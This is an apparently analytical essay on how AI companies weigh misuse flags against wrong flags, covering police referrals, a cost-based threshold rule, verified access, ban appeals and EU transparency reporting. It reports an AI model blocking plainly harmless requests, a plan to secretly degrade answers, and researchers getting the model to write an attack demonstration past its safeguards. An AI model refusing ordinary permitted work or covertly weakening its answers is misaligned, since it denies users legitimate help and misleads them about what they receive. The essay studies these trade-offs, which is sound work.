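In the table, the people who made the plainest threats, such as the farmer and the woman in Florida, did not attack anyone, while the user in Tumbler Ridge, who had apparently written only scenarios, killed eight people. This difference could be entirely due to police intervention, because police reached the people who made plain threats and nobody reached the user in Tumbler Ridge. The pattern therefore doesn't show that people who announce violence are less dangerous than those who don't.

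What police find can still be evidence of intent. Suppose they find poison, bomb parts or messages to an accomplice in 60% of cases where the user is planning an attack and 5% of cases where the user isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12. If the chance that a referred user was planning an attack was 10% before police investigated, such a find would raise it to 57%, and finding nothing would lower it to about 4%. A legally owned gun would be much weaker evidence where many harmless people own one. If 80% of planners and 40% of other people there had guns, finding one would raise the chance from 10% to only 18%.

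Charges are a less consistent measure, because countries define crimes differently. In Florida, the woman is charged with making written threats, a felony. The threat itself is the offence, so a conviction would not establish that she was going to shoot anyone. In Brazil, a crime normally counts as committed only once the person has begun to carry it out, according to Teletica, and the investigation has to establish whether the farmer got that far. If OpenAI and Anthropic counted charges to measure how often they were right, the Florida referral would count as correct and the Brazilian one would not. That difference would result from the two countries' laws and would not show which person was more dangerous.

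### What the cases do establish

Tumbler Ridge is a single case, so it can't show how often people who describe violence to a chatbot go on to commit it, but it disproves the claim that they are always just talking. It also shows that software can pick out a future attacker's account months in advance. Closing an account may not even keep the user off the same service, so a company can't treat a ban as protection for anyone the user might hurt.

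The Brazilian case shows that a referral can cross a border and lead to an arrest within days. It also shows that a man can then spend weeks in custody before investigators know whether he took any step towards a crime. According to InternetUA, this was only the third time police in Brazil had acted on such a report from an AI system. Mistakes such as sending half a conversation may become rarer as companies and police get used to working together.

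In a few cases, a referral leads to a finding about what someone had done. A 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and his plan included places she often went, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* quotes him as writing, "If I can't have her then nobody can." OpenAI told the FBI. He pleaded guilty to charges that included aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, according to 0dev's *OpenAI reports Florida man to FBI over ChatGPT murder threats*, and received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

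The stalking conviction is better evidence than an arrest, because he admitted stalking a real woman. It doesn't prove that he would have killed her. But he had named a victim and a deadline and written down where to find her, so OpenAI would have been right to call the police even if he had never intended to kill her.

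## What do wrong flags cost, and how should that set the threshold?

A company can be right to act on a flag that turns out to be wrong, if acting does the user little harm compared with the harm it might prevent. How sure the company needs to be therefore depends on what it is about to do. Evidence that justifies giving someone a slightly worse answer can be far too weak to justify sending armed police to their door, because the police visit is a much more serious mistake if the person is harmless.

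### From a weaker answer to a police visit

The mildest response to a flag is to let a less capable model answer. When classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, one of the company's Opus models replies instead. At launch, developers who reached Fable 5 through their own software got a refusal unless they had switched this fallback on, so the testing company Vals AI could compare the two responses on the same questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, refusals were far worse for the user than weaker answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

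A weaker answer does more damage if the company hides it, because a researcher may build on it for weeks. After an open refusal, the researcher can reword the question or try another chatbot. Anthropic originally planned to degrade, without telling the user, Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company apologised within days and made the degradation visible to users.

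A user who gets a warning loses nothing immediately, but OpenAI considers earlier violations when it chooses a response, so the warning can count against them later. A ban can do serious harm, depending on what the account controls. When Google closed the account of the father who had photographed his son for a doctor, he lost his emails, his contacts and pictures of his son's first years, according to Hill's New York Times article. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his phone number and couldn't receive the security codes he needed for other accounts. A banned chatbot user would usually lose less, but a small business that has built its product on the model could lose its income.

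The harm from a police visit varies most. Officers who visited the man in South Korea found nothing dangerous, while the Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody without charge. In rare cases, someone dies. In December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch, who was unarmed, at his front door after a hoax caller reported a killing and hostages at his address. An AI company's referral is more reliable than a hoax call, but officers who expect a gunman can make the same mistake.

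### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepted many wrong flags when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the safeguards. A jailbreak that gets just past the classifier's boundary will often unlock only requests in the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous.

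Anthropic's main reason was the size of the possible harm. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could provide capabilities unavailable elsewhere to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate such work from ordinary biology, and it says waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

This is a good argument for a wide margin at launch, because biologists would have had to use an older model either way, and programmers and most other people got the better one sooner. But the argument weakens with time, because the company can no longer justify a block by comparing it with a short delay.

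At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some of the requests the safeguards caught were plainly harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" and getting a downgrade, though the same question worked a day or so later. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites bug reports from users. In one, a user complained that Fable 5 would not help edit the résumé of an application security architect. In another, a user asked Anthropic to allow work on management software for laboratories that do no research.

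Independent testers found rates much higher than 5% in some fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of about 8% across the main set of tasks from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, and a refusal rate of about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

These figures are compatible with Anthropic's average, because most people don't use Claude for biology or security. The numbers below are invented.

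| Subject | Sessions | Sessions with a block | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Cybersecurity | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Everything else | 96,000 | 480 | 0.5% |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,580 | 3.6% |

A company that looked only at the bottom row would think its safeguards rarely interfered with anyone's work, while a biologist would find the model almost useless. In Vals AI's real results, too, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on the science questions by 38 percentage points.

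In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but this figure is an average too. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 biology sessions in the table come from professional researchers, and the classifier blocks all of them. An 85% cut reduces the 1,900 blocks to 285. If 200 of those are still researchers' sessions, only 85 of the other 1,800 sessions are blocked. The block rate for everyday questions then drops from 94% to about 5%, while the rate for researchers stays at 100%. In September, Anthropic was still sending questions about life sciences research and development to its Opus models.

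Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish what share of those requests the old and new classifiers missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the update made the system more accurate or just more permissive. The September change to the cybersecurity safeguards did make them more permissive, by allowing searches for software vulnerabilities. That was part of the reason users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session.

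### Uneven errors and people who stop asking

An overall error rate can hide differences between social groups as well as professions. The dialect study by Sap and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on biased labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American schoolchildren.

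Both studies tested older systems that did different jobs, so their figures don't apply to today's misuse classifiers. But a company that publishes only one overall false positive rate could have the same problem without outsiders noticing. It could check by comparing false positive rates on harmless conversations about the same subjects in different languages and dialects. It could also report the rates separately for professions that often use alarming words.

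People also change what they ask when they think someone is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Monthly views fell from about 3 million to about 2.2 million within two months. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker found a similar drop in Google searches for terms that might get people into trouble with the US government.

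Most people who read about terrorism are not planning an attack, so most of those who stopped were probably harmless. The studies concern government surveillance, and people may react less strongly to a company's checks, or more strongly once they read that chats have led to arrests. Changes in the news could also explain part of the decline.

Fable 5 provides one clear example of an organisation that stayed away. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to hand over secret questions. (Anthropic later let eligible customers use the model without this storage.)

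A count of wrong flags leaves out the harm to people who are afraid to ask. Someone who keeps quiet about a violent partner's threats never triggers a classifier, and their silence may even make the company's false positive rate look better.

### A threshold based on costs

Doctors also have to act on uncertain evidence. In *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975), Pauker and Kassirer showed how to work out the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient. The treatment may hurt someone who is well and help someone who is ill, and the threshold depends on the size of these two effects. The same reasoning applies to flags, using four quantities:

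- p is the probability that this user will cause the harm if the company does nothing.
- F is the cost of acting against a harmless user.
- M is the cost of the harm.
- e is the chance that acting prevents the harm.

If the company does nothing, the expected cost is pM. If it acts, there is a probability of 1 − p that the user is harmless and acting costs F. There is also a probability of p that the user is dangerous, and then the harm still happens with probability 1 − e. The expected cost of acting is therefore:

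(1 − p)F + p(1 − e)M

Acting is better when this is less than pM, which simplifies to (1 − p)F < peM. Solving for p gives the rule:

act when p > F ÷ (F + eM)

Suppose the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful ban, and a ban prevents it half the time. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 500), or about 0.2%, which is one dangerous user among 501 flagged users. Banning all 501 wrongs 500 people, but it also has a one in two chance of preventing a harm as bad as 1,000 wrongful bans. On average, that prevents as much harm as 500 wrongful bans cause, so the company should act only if the dangerous share is higher than one in 501.

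The threshold rises when a response hurts innocent people more or works less often. In the next table, a wrongful ban counts as 1 and the harm as 1,000. The other values are illustrative.

| Response | Cost if wrong (F) | Chance it works (e) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker answer | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Ban | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Ban that most users get around | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Police referral | 100 | 80% | 11% |

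The police referral needs a probability more than 50 times as high as an effective ban does, even though it works more often. Its 11% threshold is only the point at which a referral becomes better than doing nothing. A company that can also ban the user should compare the referral with the ban. In this example, choosing the referral adds 99 to the damage from a mistake and 30 percentage points to the chance of preventing the harm, so the threshold for choosing it over a ban is 99 ÷ (99 + 300), or about 25%.

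In the earlier example of the chatbot with 1.2 billion users, about 0.9% of the people the classifier flagged were planning serious violence. If everyone planning violence would carry it out, the rule would justify banning everyone flagged, including about 1.2 million harmless people. After a careful review, 13% of the users still flagged were planning violence. That percentage is high enough to make a referral better than doing nothing, but not better than a ban.

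If only one in ten people who plan violence carry it out, the probability of harm is the earlier figure of 0.09%, which is too low even for a ban. A company will act far too often if it treats the share of flags that are correct about intent, or about a breach of its rules, as the probability of harm.

A company also shouldn't apply the average probability for all flagged users to each person. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of flagged users have an 8% chance of being dangerous, and the rest have about 0.11%. The average is still 0.9%. If the threshold for a ban is 0.2%, the company should ban only the top tenth, about 121,000 people instead of 1.2 million. It would still ban nearly nine in ten of the dangerous users it flagged.

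F, the harm from a wrong flag, should include the harm to other people whom the response scares away. Suppose that each wrongful ban leads 20 others to avoid asking a useful question, and that each unasked question does a twentieth as much harm as the ban. F then doubles, and the threshold for a ban rises from 0.2% to about 0.4%.

### Objections to the rule

A large enough harm can justify acting on almost any flag. Suppose refusing a student's biology question does 1 unit of harm and an engineered pandemic does a billion. If a refusal has a one in two chance of preventing the pandemic, the threshold for refusing is a probability of misuse of about 1 in 500 million. A company could use that threshold to refuse nearly every question about viruses, and nobody could show that the true probability was lower.

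One reply is that refusing is much less likely to prevent a pandemic than the example assumes, because a pandemic requires many steps after the question, and refusing prevents almost nothing if a textbook has the same answer. Another is that wrong flags can also lead to deaths, if a wide margin delays a vaccine or a cancer drug. These replies make the threshold less extreme, but the company still has to guess the values. If it overestimates M tenfold, its threshold will be about ten times too low.

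An incident in June shows how little a block may prevent. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's investigation found that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

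Under the rule, the extra wrong flags were hard to justify if attackers could use another model. But the US government had responded to Amazon's report by placing export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. The extra wrong flags may have been worth accepting to get the model back, but then much of their benefit was in reassuring the government rather than protecting against hackers.

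The rule also adds up harms to different people. A low threshold protects potential victims but harms novelists, biologists and security testers, often repeatedly. The company sets the threshold but bears only part of the harm from wrongful flags or missed misuse. If it gives a wrongful ban only a hundredth of its true weight, because it loses little more than a subscription, its threshold drops from 0.2% to 0.002%. With scams, a company may set the threshold too high, because it loses almost nothing when nobody traces the victims' losses to its chatbot.

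Some people reject this kind of calculation when it involves coercion. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This can be read as a comparison of harms, in which punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, and the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. Many people instead take it to mean that the state may not punish someone on weak evidence, however much good it expects to do. The philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a general view of this kind, in which rights limit what anyone may do to a person and are not just one more harm to weigh.

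Courts sometimes take a similar approach. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched the records of universities and other bodies for young Muslim men who might be hidden terrorists. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that such searches require specific evidence of a concrete danger, and that a general threat of terrorism is not enough, however severe the possible attack.

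This objection is strongest for police referrals, because people have a right not to have police enter their home without good reason. Users have no obvious right to an answer from the best available model, so a company can reasonably set its threshold for giving a weaker answer by weighing the possible harms. Someone who makes this objection could still accept a referral like the one about the Florida man who named his ex-girlfriend and a deadline, because the evidence was about him specifically. They would object to referring someone only because a classifier had put them in a group with a 1% risk, even if the rule supported it.

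The threshold is harder to set when the possible harm is enormous. Many people who normally put rights first would accept a police visit to an innocent chemist if it had a 1% chance of stopping a nerve gas attack, but probably not 54 days in custody on the same evidence. A company that refers a user to the police can't control which of these will follow.

### Verified access

Raising the threshold reduces wrong flags but misses more misuse, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both mistakes, a company needs better evidence, and it can get some for professionals by checking who they are. Suppose 10,000 people send similar-looking prompts asking for help with breaking into computer systems, and 9,900 are honest security testers while 100 are criminals. A verification programme approves 80% of the testers and 2% of the criminals.

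| | Honest testers | Criminals | Share who are criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Approved | 7,920 | 2 | 0.03% |
| Not approved | 1,980 | 98 | 4.7% |

Without verification, a company that blocked a random half of the requests would wrongly block 4,950 testers and help 50 criminals. If it helped only approved users, it would wrongly block 1,980 testers and help two criminals. It could also use a stricter threshold for the people it hasn't approved, since they are now more likely to be criminals.

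Verification can be quick. A security researcher described in AppSec Santa (2026) ran into a block on an earlier Claude model and had approval within three hours. The researcher thought the block was "the right call". Anthropic says its target is two days for the basic level of its cybersecurity programme and two weeks for penetration testing, though penetration testing reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Approved users may still run into some wrong blocks.

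Some honest people are probably less likely than others to get approval. AppSec Santa suggests that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research or conference talks. Individuals can't apply for the level that allows penetration testing. A small testing firm without an accreditation or a similar credential must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two certified testers. An honest student or new freelancer may have no such evidence to offer. Verification also makes such people look more suspicious, because in the table it raises the share of criminals among those without approval from 1% to 4.7%.

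Biologists got access later. In September, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in a programme for life scientists it developed with the US government. By November, researchers could apply to use a model with looser biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, but the programme is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI.

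A wrongly approved user can do more damage than an ordinary user because approval unlocks more help, so OpenAI and Anthropic add security requirements. OpenAI checks whether individuals in its cybersecurity programme have hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to steal. Anthropic requires everyone in its own programme to accept some form of data storage so that it can monitor misuse. These measures reduce the risk from approved accounts, but users have to give up some privacy and prove their identity.

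Verification would do little for many of the people whom violence classifiers wrongly flag. Thriller writers have no licence to show, and a published novelist could still be planning an attack. Someone with an embarrassing or frightening question may want to ask a chatbot because they can stay anonymous, and some of these people would not ask if they had to show a passport first.

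## What do appeals and checks of flagged accounts reveal about error rates?

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It therefore reversed about 10.6% of the bans that users appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is an error rate, and to estimate one, a company has to check accounts whose owners never appealed, including accounts that it never flagged.

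### Four half-years of bans and appeals

Anthropic has published the same three counts since the second half of 2024, starting with *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages in this table are calculated from those counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
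| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest period, Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts as in the previous one and overturned about 25 times as many bans. The share of banned users who appealed stayed about the same, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled.

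The bans may have become less accurate, the staff who decide appeals may have become more generous, or the mix of bans may have changed. For the first two periods, Anthropic's pages mention only breaches of its usage policy. Starting with the page for late 2025, they also list breaches of the terms of service and of the policy on supported countries. Someone banned because their connection seemed to come from an unsupported country can win an appeal by showing where they live, without anyone having misjudged their intent. The totals don't separate these cases from bans for fraud or violence, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

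The columns also don't cover the same accounts. Someone banned in December who appeals in January is counted in one period's bans and the next period's appeals.

### Why neither percentage is an error rate

An outsider can't calculate a false positive rate for bans from Anthropic's counts, because they don't include the number of harmless users. Appeals are more relevant to the share of bans that are wrong (one minus precision), but they are a poor guide even to that because few people appeal.

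If Anthropic overturned every wrong ban that users appealed, and no others, then the 42,000 reversals include every wrongly banned user who appealed. The total number of wrongly banned users also depends on how many didn't appeal.

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrong bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3% | 1,400,000 | 12% |

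The last row is plausible, since there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Wrongly banned users may appeal more often than others because they have a better case. A novelist with two years of notes in an account has good reason to appeal. But a student with an empty free account may just switch to another chatbot, and a scammer may appeal because they have nothing to lose.

Davy describes the same difficulty at Meta in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, the company's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy concludes that Meta had wrongly removed at least somewhat more material, but the figures don't show how much more, because some people and groups are much more likely to appeal than others.

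The company also decides appeals against its own bans. If the staff who hear appeals share the reviewers' assumptions, they will uphold many wrong bans. Reversal rates vary widely across social media platforms and online shops. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that very large services in the EU fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% for YouTube and 93.5% for the clothing retailer SHEIN. These rates are a poor guide to the two companies' relative accuracy, because a seller disputing a product listing and a user disputing a deleted video bring very different cases.

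In the same half-year, independent dispute bodies decided 7,770 cases and ruled against the service in 85.5% of them, a higher rate than in the services' own reviews. Users brought roughly one such dispute for every 3,000 complaints that the services had decided themselves, so these may have been unusually strong cases. Maynard points out that the data can't show whether this explains the higher rate or whether the services are too lenient on themselves. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about six social media platforms and no AI chatbot, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

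Appeals are still useful. A sudden rise in successful appeals, like the one at Anthropic, can alert a company to a faulty classifier or a badly written rule. An appeal also lets the user add facts that the log doesn't contain, such as a tester's contract or a nurse's request for a photo. But appeals can't reveal misuse that the company missed, because users appeal only when the company has acted against them.

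### Rereading a random sample of bans

A company can estimate its share of wrong bans much better by rereading a random sample of all bans than by relying on the 398,000 appeals. Suppose reviewers reread 400 of the 11.4 million bans, chosen at random, and judge 40 of them wrong. The company would then estimate that 10% of all bans are wrong, with a 95% range of about 7% to 13%. (A range calculated this way contains the true value in about 95% of samples.) At five minutes a case, the review would take about 33 hours.

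Reviewers reread a random sample of bans, so chance, rather than the user, decides which ones they check. Separate figures for fraud, hacking and violence would require a larger sample, and even that would measure only precision, the share of bans that were correct. To estimate sensitivity, the share of misusing accounts that get flagged, the company also has to review accounts it didn't flag.

### Partial verification

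Doctors have a similar problem when they evaluate a test. They send patients with suspicious scans for a biopsy but rarely biopsy patients whose scans look normal. Checking only some cases, usually those already flagged, is called partial verification, and it makes a test look better at finding disease than it is. Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, showed how to correct for this bias.

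Suppose a company has 1 million accounts and its classifier flags 10,000. Reviewers check all 10,000 and confirm misuse in 6,000. They also check a random sample of 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged accounts and find misuse in two.

If the company simply counted the accounts it had checked, it would find that the classifier had caught 6,000 of 6,002 cases, a sensitivity of 99.97%. This is far too high, because reviewers checked every flagged account but only 1 in 990 of the others. Each of the two missed cases has to stand for 990 accounts:

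missed cases = 2 ÷ 1,000 × 990,000 = 1,980

sensitivity = 6,000 ÷ (6,000 + 1,980) = 75%

The correction also changes the other measures.

| | Counting only checked accounts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts with misuse | 55% | 0.8% |
| Sensitivity | 99.97% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 80% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

Precision stays the same because reviewers checked every flagged account.

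The 75% estimate of sensitivity is very uncertain because it rests on only two cases of misuse found among 1,000 unflagged accounts. The 95% range for the share of unflagged accounts with misuse runs from about 0.024% to 0.72%, which means between about 240 and 7,130 missed cases and a sensitivity between 46% and 96%. A company that reported only the 75% would be hiding the possibility that its classifier misses more than half of all misuse.

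The correction assumes that, among accounts with the same classifier result, the ones reviewers check are no more likely to involve misuse than the rest. A random sample meets this condition, but a set of accounts reported by users doesn't, because people report accounts when something looks wrong. If reviewers checked 1,000 unflagged accounts that other people had reported and found misuse in 100, the same arithmetic would give 99,000 missed cases and a sensitivity of 6%.

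### When the sample finds nothing

Finding no misuse in a random sample doesn't mean there is none. If the true share of misuse among unflagged accounts is p, the chance that n random accounts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

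If the 1,000 checks had found no misuse, the company could say with 95% confidence that misuse made up less than about 0.3% of unflagged accounts. Those accounts could still include up to 2,970 cases of misuse, so the classifier's sensitivity would be at least 67%.

Random checks of unflagged accounts can measure how much spam or fraud a classifier misses, but measuring how many future attackers it misses would take impractically large samples because they are so rare. In the example of the chatbot with 1.2 billion users, the classifier missed 1,200 people planning violence, or about one in a million of those it didn't flag. At 1,440 accounts a day, the same pace at which they review conversations, the earlier team of 20 reviewers would need nearly two years to check a million accounts and would expect to find one such person.

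Companies can use their reviewers' time better by checking some groups of accounts more heavily than others. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this on comments from news sites. They sorted the comments into groups by a classifier's score, had people label a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. The best versions needed up to half as many labels as a simple random sample. On six Reddit forums, the method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the results, because people still decide which comments break the rules.

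Accounts with low scores still need checking, because they may include the users who disguised their purpose best. Suppose 1,500 of the 1,980 missed cases are among the 10,000 accounts just below the threshold, and the other 480 are spread among 980,000 accounts with lower scores. If reviewers check 200 accounts in the first group, they will find about 30 cases and can estimate the 1,500 fairly well. If they check 800 in the second group, they will most likely find none, and by the rule of three there could still be up to about 3,700 cases in that group.

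Random checks also reduce privacy. In the example, reviewers read the conversations of 998 people who had done nothing to attract attention. OpenAI's plan to encrypt chats could make these checks impossible.

### Selective labels

With partial verification, someone could have checked the truth but didn't. In other cases, the decision itself prevents anyone from learning the truth, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call the selective labels problem. Their main example is a judge deciding whether a defendant should await trial at home or in jail. We can find out whether the defendant would commit another crime at home only if the judge releases him.

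A ban hides the outcome in the same way, and more rereading of old conversations won't reveal it.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution that uses differences in leniency between judges. It could also work for account reviewers. Suppose a company randomly assigns 100 flagged accounts to each of two reviewers. The lenient reviewer bans 50 and the strict one bans 80. Of the 20 accounts the strict reviewer leaves open, four later turn out to involve misuse.

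The company can now test whether a classifier would have chosen better than the strict reviewer. It takes the 50 accounts that the lenient reviewer left open and hypothetically bans the 30 with the highest scores. This leaves 20 accounts open, as many as the strict reviewer left. If only one of the classifier's 20 later involves misuse, the classifier made the better choices. With so few accounts, the difference could be due to chance, so a real test would need thousands.

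The method depends on both reviewers getting similar cases. It also can't show what would have happened if the 50 accounts that even the lenient reviewer banned had stayed open. Those include the most alarming accounts, and no company should leave a suspected attacker's account open just to collect data.

### The reviewers are still the standard

In all these calculations, "misuse" means whatever a reviewer judged to be misuse. Statistical correction can account for how accounts were chosen for review, but it can't correct reviewers' mistakes, and in a random sample even rare mistakes greatly distort the estimates.

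In the example, reviewers found misuse in two of 1,000 unflagged accounts. If they wrongly see misuse in 1 of every 500 harmless accounts, they would report about two cases even if the classifier had missed none. All 1,980 estimated missed cases could therefore be reviewer errors. Reviewers who are right about 99.8% of harmless accounts would be exceptionally accurate by the standards of most studies of agreement, but still too inaccurate to estimate how many cases the classifier missed.

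The company can have several people reread each apparent case of misuse without knowing the first verdict or whether the classifier had flagged the account. This removes many careless errors, but not a misunderstanding that all the readers share.

Davy compares missed rule-breaking on platforms to crimes that nobody reports to the police. Criminologists have to estimate the number of these crimes from surveys, while a platform can sample everything on its own service and judge it. This is an advantage in enforcing rules about what people may post, but it helps much less in judging intent, because a chatbot company can have the whole conversation and still not know what the user meant to do.

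### Accuracy under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online services deal with illegal and forbidden content, requires all but small companies to report on their content moderation at least once a year. The reports must include the number of complaints and reversals, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the companies' automated tools. Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations for providers of intermediary services* reproduces the full text of this requirement, Article 15 of the DSA.

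The Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues show why this matters with a simple filter that removed comments containing any of ten words. About 100,000 of the 1.7 million comments were toxic. The filter caught only a third of these, and 42% of what it removed was harmless. Its accuracy was still nearly 95% because, as in the chatbot example, harmless cases far outnumbered harmful ones. Wei and colleagues argue that companies should report precision and recall (another word for sensitivity).

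The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) moved in this direction. Its reporting template has separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall, and asks for them for each moderation system, such as each classifier. The largest social media platforms first had to use it for the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results, including these:

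| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

YouTube's automated tools for checking users' content were almost 99% accurate, but by the company's own figures they caught fewer than 2 in 1,000 violations. Facebook's tools had an accuracy that rounds to 100%, but they missed nearly half of the violations.

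Outsiders can't easily check these numbers. Trujillo and colleagues compared counts of moderation actions in the companies' reports with a public EU database that should contain the same actions. Excluding advertisements, YouTube's report listed 29.95 million actions against violations of its terms that YouTube had found itself, while the database listed 0.17 million. Recall figures deserve even more caution than these counts, because they also depend on how the company looked for the violations it had missed. Davy calls the accuracy information published under this rule so far "essentially meaningless".

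### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI's first report under the Act covered most of 2024. It said that a new version of the company's moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, but didn't give the error rate before or after. It also said that violations that could lead to an account's closure were typically determined by manual review. Article 15 requires companies to report the accuracy of their automated tools, but not how often their human reviewers are wrong.

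For 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a short explanation and put the data in separate spreadsheets based on the European Commission's template. Neither explanation gives an error rate. OpenAI mentions human oversight and safeguards against mistakes. In the overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic warns that the template isn't always suitable for a service like Claude.ai and that the data cover only the features to which the Act applies.

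That limit could exclude many AI chats. The Act deals mainly with content that users provide and a service stores or spreads, such as posts and videos, while a chat is usually private and the AI writes half of it. In its *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for January to June 2026, Microsoft argues that Bing's search and AI features generally don't carry out "content moderation" in the Act's sense, because users don't provide the content and Bing doesn't host it. Microsoft says it tracks precision, recall and error rates for the classifiers that screen users' prompts, but the report doesn't include the values. It does include a count of 1,817 appeals about image and video creation.

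So even a complete spreadsheet might not answer the question about misuse. Readers could not use a recall figure for blocked web links to estimate how many fraudsters a chat classifier misses. To interpret any figure for chats, they would need to know whether reviewers had checked a random sample of unflagged conversations, how large the sample was, and who decided what counted as misuse.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

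On 31 August 2026, the EU put ChatGPT in the Digital Services Act's strictest category, as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Anthropic said its own numbers were well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025, so the category's extra duties wouldn't apply to Claude at that size.

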